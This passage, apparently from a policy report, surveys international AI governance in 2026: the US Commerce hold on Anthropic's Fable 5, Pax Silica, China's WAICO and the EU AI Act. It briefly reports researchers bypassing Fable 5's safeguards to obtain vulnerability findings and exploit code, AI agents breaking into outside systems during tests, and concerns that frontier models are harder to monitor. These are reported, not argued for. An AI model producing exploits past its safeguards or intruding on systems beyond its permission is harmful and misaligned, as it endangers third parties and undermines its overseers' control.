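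Spain's delegate, who also spoke for Costa Rica, replied in February that AI creates an interdependence requiring rules "that no State can build by itself". Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary now at the Brookings Institution, reaches a similar view in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026). He cites joint research with European colleagues which found that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone. This finding supports some kind of cooperation but does not show that the UN is the right place for it. Kerry himself recommends the G7 and the network of national AI safety institutes.

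The United States also argued that the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Even within those limits, the UN could discuss many AI issues, including cyberattacks as a matter of peace and surveillance as a matter of human rights.

### Licences for chips

The United States does not need the UN to influence who gets AI. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export sensitive goods, software or technology. It can do this by publishing a general rule or by sending a single company a private "is informed" letter, which says that certain sales now need a licence. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a public rule.

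The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have gone much further, capping the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy and requiring licences to export the parameters of the most capable closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said stifled innovation. Those countries therefore avoided the caps, but they also have no guaranteed quota. In January 2026 the Commerce Department also relaxed its policy on China, and began reviewing sales of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal.

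Chip controls have two large gaps. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Chinese companies can rent machines abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate such remote use. The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown.

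### Thirty days' early access

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals with the models themselves. Under the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they can choose together with the government. The public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days come before this limited release. Kerry writes that the administration had first considered 90 days.

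The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the tests and the voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order did not itself define a covered model or provide new money, and a developer can decline to take part. Tanner and colleagues add that the order does not specify what officials should evaluate during the 30 days. It also does not connect the scheme to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had testing agreements with five developers.

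For other countries, the choice of partners may matter more than the tests, because it determines who can repair their software first. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in the United States as possible early users. It gives foreign governments no say in the selection, although hospitals and banks in their countries often run the same software.

Section 3 of the order also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one under a different law.

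### The hold on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

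The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was testing its own defence, but if the result is right, the government was denying foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere.

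Some observers also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restriction.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use either model, and made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company's older models stayed available, which softened the effect on customers abroad.

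| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks about adding other partners |

### Is an answer from a chatbot an export?

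Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. Lutnick had relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

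The second provision is an odd basis for an order that applied equally to Canadians and Japanese. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines a more basic difficulty, which is whether remote use counts as an export at all. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and receives an answer, but never gets the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department itself had taken the view, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. The House also passed a bill to add remote use to the law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

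The government could reply in two ways. First, a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, so access can transfer some of what the original model has learned. Second, the answers may themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to build tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers the second theory arguable and the legal framework at least plausible. But the second theory supports a ban on particular kinds of answer much better than a ban on all foreign use, and the letter named whole models.

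Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Among other things, they asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the law requires for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

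These were American procedures, so a foreign ministry that had lost access to the model had no formal role in any of them and could only ask Washington or wait.

### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often.

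The company also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, computing power for government research and prompt warnings of misuse. Much of this resembles what Executive Order 14409 invites developers to offer voluntarily. Other developers presumably know that the department can send them a letter if they decline. However, cooperating did little to protect Anthropic, which says it had spent weeks before the release testing Fable's safeguards with the American and British governments.

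In all, Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and no UN organ had the power to restore it.

Kerry argues that the hold undermined the administration's own aim of getting the world to adopt American AI. He compares it with 2013, when he was running the Commerce Department and Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led Europeans to look for other suppliers. The European Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called the hold "another wake-up call". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the decision showed the export programme no longer mattered to those in charge.

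Kerry also cites a count of 46 countries putting public money into some 135 "sovereign" AI projects. Many must have begun before June, so the hold cannot have caused them all, but it gave their supporters a concrete example to use in the next budget debate. Where the projects get their chips will determine whether they reduce dependence, and most will have to buy them from American designers.

### What Pax Silica offers

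While Fable 5 was still unavailable, Lutnick proposed at the G7 summit in France giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The State Department already had a group of such partners in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and critical minerals. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

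Its members sign a short, non-binding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces. They express the intention to:

- reduce "coercive dependencies" and work with reliable suppliers;
- coordinate how they protect sensitive technology and screen foreign investment;
- respond together to state-subsidised overproduction and dumping;
- build data centres and networks that "countries or entities of concern" do not control.

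These points mostly concern China, although the declaration does not mention it. In return, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, from minerals to frontier models. The declaration specifies no quantity, price or date, and does not promise that access will continue.

Ten more members joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Five were Latin American (Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Argentina and Chile), and the others were the EU, three of its members (Germany, the Netherlands and Greece) and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. The group and its associates now include the home countries of NVIDIA (the United States), ASML (the Netherlands) and TSMC (Taiwan). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by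 August. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement in favour of "pro-growth" regulation, in which they said they would explore exporting AI systems jointly.

The funding is much less certain than the membership. In March the State Department announced plans to provide $250 million in foreign assistance for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. The sum is a twelfth of the UN's target for its Global Fund for AI, and none of it is specifically for giving members computing power. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by the small American outlet Bureaucracy Times, could not determine from public records how much the government had set aside or spent.

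The most concrete project is a system for checking shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama's ports. It would help American officials enforce export controls by making it easier to spot chips headed for forbidden buyers. Exporters with verified cargo would clear customs faster, giving Panama quicker trade and perhaps some investment. The State Department offered up to $50 million for the system, though the public notice listed the programme's estimated total funding as $0. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no record of an award.

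### Costa Rica and El Salvador join both

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. Both countries joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before the Dialogue opened in Geneva, although Helberg had presented the group as part of an alternative to the UN's approach.

They had little reason to choose between the declaration and the UN resolution, because neither binds them or forbids taking part in the other. The UN gives a small country a vote, a chance to chair meetings and some say over the wording of future rules. Pax Silica gives it contact with the government that controls the export licences, and possibly with investors. That contact probably matters to Costa Rica, where Intel has operated since the 1990s. Different ministries may also have handled the two decisions,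 in which case the decisions reflect separate opportunities more than a single strategy.

Larger members do the same. Australia, Israel and South Korea joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel in February, two months after signing the Pax Silica declaration, and Britain also spoke in support of it. So far, membership has not required governments to adopt the American position at the UN. It is also poor evidence that they have lost faith in the UN, since signing requires so little of them.

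Neither membership offers much protection against losing access to AI. The order of 12 June made no exception for Pax Silica's members, so British and Japanese users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Costa Rica and El Salvador signed the declaration while that order was still in force. Signing may help them argue for an exemption next time, but it does not entitle them to one.

The group may also be developing an inner circle. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI and one on protecting technology. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but not Costa Rica or El Salvador. Most of the nine have chip industries, large investment funds or big markets to bargain with.

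## China: support for the UN and a new organisation in Shanghai

Chinese diplomats call the UN the main channel for governing AI. But on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. Chinese companies also publish the most capable open-weight models, which other countries can use without joining any organisation.

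### Three years of proposals

China's first proposal was the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a declaration that set up no institution. Its organising ideas were openness, equality, respect for sovereignty, mutual benefit and development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

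In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, a China-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. India's World reports that China also introduced a capacity-building plan to help developing countries with infrastructure and technical skills.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, together with a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the plan as a thirteen-point road map that emphasises multilateral work on safety and infrastructure, among other things. When the UN appointed its Scientific Panel in February 2026, China asked the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

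These proposals all stress wider access to AI and the equality of states. Most UN members want both, and China gives up little by supporting them.

### What the agreement created

WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO is not a UN agency, so neither he nor the General Assembly can give it instructions.

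SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that a Council will make WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The agreement also allows for observers. India's World adds that the mandate includes technical standards, interoperability and open-source AI as well as capacity-building.

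Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press, lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research and exchanges on policy and technology. The second is to match countries that need AI with suppliers. The third is to support the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact. If a health ministry wanted software for reading X-rays, for example, WAICO could introduce it to a Chinese developer and train the ministry's staff.

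Yicai also reports that members may cooperate with anyone else and that joining will place no "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. These terms make it easy to join, but they support some observers' view that WAICO offers few firm commitments. In June, Guey and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet defined who would pay, who would decide, or how such an open organisation could make effective rules. The agreement now contains decision procedures and membership terms, but neither the ministry's account nor Yicai's mentions a budget, compulsory contributions or a supply of computing power.

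The most clearly quantified offer is 5,000 training places for developing countries, which the research centre Tsinghua CISS (2026) lists among the results of the July conference in Shanghai. An equal split among the 134 developing countries that negotiated together over the Panel would give each about 37 places. That could noticeably help a small regulator, but it would not provide computing hardware for its staff.

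China's legislature approved the agreement in early November, making China the first country to ratify it, according to the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Governments that sign a treaty of this kind are normally not bound by it until they ratify it. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China would keep working to get the organisation running, so four months after the ceremony it still existed mainly as an agreement.

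### Who joined and who stayed away

The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

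Many governments were interested enough to attend but did not sign. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the ceremony.

India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country is among the founders, and expects none to join. This is a fair description of the group, but Kazakhstan has ties to both sides. It joined Pax Silica in late June, and three weeks later its minister for AI signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan may want to keep suppliers on both sides available.

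Computing power may be as concentrated inside WAICO as it is worldwide. In the 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had 75% of the known computing power, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. Suppose WAICO's other members owned half of that 10%, which is generous because Japan and the Western European countries are outside the group. China would then have 15 of the members' 20 percentage points, or 75%. Even with equal votes in the Council, a member that wanted compute from the organisation would mostly be asking China, because China would own most of the machines.

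### How WAICO differs from the UN's own bodies

Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's proposed design with fourteen other AI institutions and agreements. They gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several themes, and combined five of these scores into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also rated how strongly each body emphasises closing the gap between countries, and gave it one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows some of their results from June, a month before the signing. The Hiroshima Process is the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers.

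| Body or agreement | Who may join | Orientation | Emphasis on closing the gap (0–2) | Organisation in place (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| The UN's Panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| The G7's Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |

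Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines open membership, no test of political values and a focus on development. They interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to contest the rules of the old ones.

The index makes the difference from the UN look more precise than it is. It adds three themes and subtracts two, so a body that fully emphasised all five would score +1 instead of zero. It also treats safety as the opposite of development, although China's 2025 plan includes safety and controllability among its principles. WAICO's score comes from China's statements about a body that did not yet exist, while several other scores come from negotiated texts. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this last problem.

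The UN's Panel and Dialogue are also open to all countries and received the same top score for closing the gap. WAICO differs from them mainly in that it is not anchored in human rights. A government that other countries criticise for its surveillance may prefer such a forum, but the people under surveillance would have less to appeal to there.

The signing has made the last column out of date. WAICO now has a charter, decision procedures and a defined membership, so it would score at least three points, level with the UN's two bodies. The points measure formal structure, not whether WAICO will have the money or staff to act.

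### Models that need no treaty

On 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated from benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

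A model three months behind the frontier is good enough for most of what a ministry or business needs, though benchmarks do not cover everything and three months can be a large gap in ability when models improve quickly. Users keep control of their data and their copy of the model, even under an order like the American one on Fable 5, but they also take on the safety risks of open weights.

For now, models are the easiest thing for China to share, because copying one costs almost nothing, while every chip sent abroad leaves one fewer for China's own developers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes a scarcity of leading chips for training models, running them and testing their safety. Partly because of this scarcity, Huawei has designed a system that links up to 8,192 of its own processors into one machine. If Huawei could make enough of these systems to export, WAICO might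 have hardware to offer.

Running the largest models still takes a lot of equipment. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. An NVIDIA H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the user would need at least 13, or about $450,000 of hardware at the prices xAI paid for its Colossus machine. Serving many people at once would take more chips. A national health service could afford this, but a district hospital would probably have to use a smaller model or rent machines from a cloud company, which could cut off its service.

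Users also depend on the developer for the next version, and it is unclear whether Chinese releases are becoming less open. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October without its weights, which it has since released. A delay like this lets a company sell access before others can run the model themselves, and scarce computing power gives it another reason to seek paying customers. But a Chinese official promised in July to provide high-performance open-source models to the world, according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026), though this does not oblige any company to publish its next model. One delayed release is too little to establish a trend. A better test would be whether the leading Chinese developers keep publishing their strongest models, and how long they wait to do so.

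### Does China strengthen the UN or compete with it?

China has supported the UN's work on AI. It voted for the Panel's members, nominated a centre for Guterres's capacity-building network and sponsored Resolution 78/311. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool model testing at ITU's July summit. When China proposed WAICO in 2025, officials presented it as a supplement to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

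Chinese experts have made the case for the UN at greater length. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the* (2025) proposes a system of AI governance centred on the UN. Zeng Yi, who had served on the UN's advisory body, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The report also presents WAICO as a Chinese contribution to global governance, and evidently treats it as compatible with a UN-centred system.

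Tanner and colleagues write that China wants to build "an alternative institutional structure", and Chatham House refers to China's "parallel multilateral systems". WAICO's planned work overlaps with the UN's capacity network, the proposed Global Fund and ITU's standards. A small foreign ministry may have only one official covering AI, who cannot follow meetings in Geneva, New York and Shanghai equally well.

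WAICO competes more directly with Pax Silica and with groups that China could not join, such as the G7, than with the UN, where China already has a vote and a veto in the Security Council. China belonged to only two of the seven initiatives in the advisory body's count, and several of the others came from those groups.

China's funding record is the strongest evidence against taking its support for the UN at face value. China pays its compulsory dues, but it has made no documented contribution to the Panel, the Digital Cooperation Fund or the Global Fund. Its record so far suggests that it uses the UN to win support for general principles and keeps practical projects where it has more control. This could weaken the UN even if China never intended it to.

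Several developments would help to distinguish the two readings.

| What to watch | If China is strengthening the UN | If China is building a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It pays into the Global Fund or the Panel as well as WAICO | It funds only WAICO and its own programmes |
| Technical standards | WAICO takes its drafts to ITU and other existing bodies | WAICO issues competing standards and members adopt them |
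| The Assembly's review of the Compact in 2027 | China and its partners vote to continue the Dialogue and give it more to do | They let the Dialogue lapse or move its work to Shanghai |
| Training and compute | Countries outside WAICO can also use them, through the UN's network | They go only to members, or to governments that support China's positions |
| Control of WAICO | Other members can outvote China and choose the head of the Secretariat | China controls appointments and most of the budget |

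More signatures on the WAICO agreement would not settle the matter, because both readings predict them.

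## The European Union and other regional blocs

The European Union builds few of the leading AI models, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine the companies that build them. Its AI Act of 2024 covers any developer that offers a model in the EU's 27 member states, wherever the developer is based. The African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the countries of Latin America have no comparable shared law, and they would find one harder to enforce because foreign developers earn less in their markets.

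### How the AI Act applies to an American company

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's influence over foreign firms the "Brussels effect". A company that wants the EU's 450 million customers has to follow EU law. It may then apply the same standard everywhere, because keeping two versions of a product costs more. It is uncertain whether AI companies will do this. Few developers would train a frontier model twice, so a European rule about training could affect users in Kenya or Peru too. But a company can cheaply vary its filters, labels and release dates by country. In 2024 Meta withheld a new Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

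Suppose a California company with no office in Europe has used 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. The company runs the model on American servers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model is on the European market as soon as people there can use it through an app, a download or a cloud service. Before then, the company must appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact.

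The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that match the most advanced models, and therefore classes it as posing "systemic risk". An NVIDIA H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would take nearly 800 years to reach the threshold, but 200,000 chips, the number in xAI's Colossus in March 2025, would take about 35 hours. The threshold is low by the standards of the largest developers. The European Commission must raise it when technology makes that necessary, but the text in force since July 2026, on the Commission's *Article 51* page, still has the original number.

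The company must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The company can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

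Those duties include evaluating the model, partly through tests in which people deliberately try to make it do harm. The company must also assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, and protect the model against theft. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital network in Lyon, the company would have to report what it knew to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Governments left even voluntary reporting of such incidents out of the Global Digital Compact.

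The company can show that it complies by following a code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission that its own methods of meeting them are adequate.

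If the company breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). With a turnover of €20 billion, the company could owe €600 million. The Commission can also demand access to the model and order the company to reduce a risk. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

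A recall would be much less effective against open-weight models. A Chinese developer that publishes a model above the threshold has the same duties as the Californian company, but the Commission could not retrieve the copies that Europeans had already downloaded. If the developer also earned little in Europe, it might not take a fine very seriously.

Countries outside the EU get only some of the information that EU law requires AI developers to disclose. Developers must publish a summary of their training material, which researchers anywhere can read, but the detailed technical documents and incident reports go to European authorities. A Kenyan regulator, for example, would have to ask those authorities for them or pass a similar law, which developers might not obey.

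The EU also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can formally alert the Commission to a model below the compute threshold, and the Commission can then classify that model as a systemic risk. The UN's Panel has no such power.

### What the Commission has enforced so far

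By December 2026 the rules for general-purpose models applied and the Commission could enforce them, but some other parts of the Act would not apply for more than another year.

| Rules | Apply from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices, such as social scoring | February 2025, with new bans on sexual deepfakes from 2 December 2026 | Enforceable |
| General-purpose models released since August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
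| General-purpose models already on sale before then | 2 August 2027 | Developers still have time |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Enforceable |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027, moved from August 2026 | Not yet in force |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, moved from August 2027 | Not yet in force |

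The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got its powers. Developers of the most powerful models got extra questions about systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

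The first serious case concerns incidents from the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests and an Anthropic model, also being tested, got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

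Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that on 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced a fine or a recall under the new powers.

The Commission's legal position is uncertain, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption puts both incidents outside the Act. The Commission could answer that, according to its own guidance, the duty to assess systemic risk includes risks from a model's development. On that reading, the offence would be a poor risk assessment, and the break-ins would be evidence of it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the lawyers are right, the Act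 has a large gap, since some of the greatest dangers from a model may arise before its release.

The AI Office also has few staff for its work. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Even if all the new staff joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Without enough staff, the office has to rely on what developers choose to tell it, as the UN's Panel does, although unlike the Panel it can fine a company that misleads it.

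### Did outside pressure cause the delay?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. Such systems include AI that employers use to choose staff, banks use to assess credit and police use in investigations. The National Law Review notes that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. High-risk systems inside regulated products got another year, until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

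The European Commission justified the delay by saying that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems in carrying out the law. Companies were waiting for technical standards that would explain how to comply, and the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out. The delay was also part of a wider campaign to simplify European laws. The EU Council's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, including some on agriculture and chemicals.

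The American government and large technology companies wanted weaker rules, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission was acting under intense pressure from both. But more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had also publicly called for a two-year pause that July. The European Parliament then approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The large majority suggests that many members had their own reasons for supporting it.

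The amendment left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged, and they began on schedule. They affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic most directly, so if Washington had dictated the delay, it would presumably have asked for relief from those powers first. American pressure probably made the postponement easier to agree on, but missing standards and European lobbying could explain it on their own.

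Fines may test European resolve more. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could draw the same reaction.

### Can rules last without computing power?

Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*. The EU alone produces roughly a sixth of the world's economic output, so Europe has little computing infrastructure for the size of its economy. Negele and colleagues also found that European companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that electricity cost much more in Europe than in the United States.

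The EU plans to build more computing capacity. It already supports a network of "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers. In April 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If all five were built and each chip were as powerful as three H100s, Europe would gain the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, slightly less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The world then had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s. If that stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the five sites would make up about 1.5% of it by the end of 2027. They would be very useful to European universities and companies, but Europe's share would still fall unless private investors built much more.

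The EU's privacy law suggests that a regulator can govern an industry based mostly elsewhere. Since 2018 the EU has applied that law to American platforms, although Europe has no rival of similar size to Google or Facebook. The EU's power comes from being a customer, because an American developer that left would lose a large source of revenue to competitors.

AI is a harder case because Europe depends on the United States for much of what it needs. If the Commission recalled a leading model, European businesses would lose access to it, and the best replacement might be another American model or a Chinese one. The American government could also cut off other models, as it did with Fable 5, or restrict the chips for the gigafactories. Europe has some power in return through ASML's chip-printing machines, but Negele and colleagues judge that its main sources of leverage give it limited influence.

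A lack of expertise may be the more immediate weakness. A privacy regulator can learn much from contracts and complaints, but judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists, secure computers and many test runs. A few hundred specialists and some rented compute would cost far less than a gigafactory. With those resources, the rules could probably survive for years, provided that governments were willing to withstand trade threats when the Commission enforced the rules.

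So far the AI Act has changed what developers disclose and how they document their tests. It does not limit how much compute a company may own, and Google can bear the cost of complying more easily than a start-up can. The Act may help smaller European firms by requiring developers to explain their models to businesses that build products on them.

### Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America

Other regions have strategies and declarations, but their organisations cannot fine an AI company.

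| Region | What is binding | What has money | Main requests to the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union, 55 members | Nothing specific to AI. A treaty on cybersecurity and personal data binds the states that have ratified it | National and private projects. The $60 billion African AI fund is a target | Compute, training and a share in decisions |
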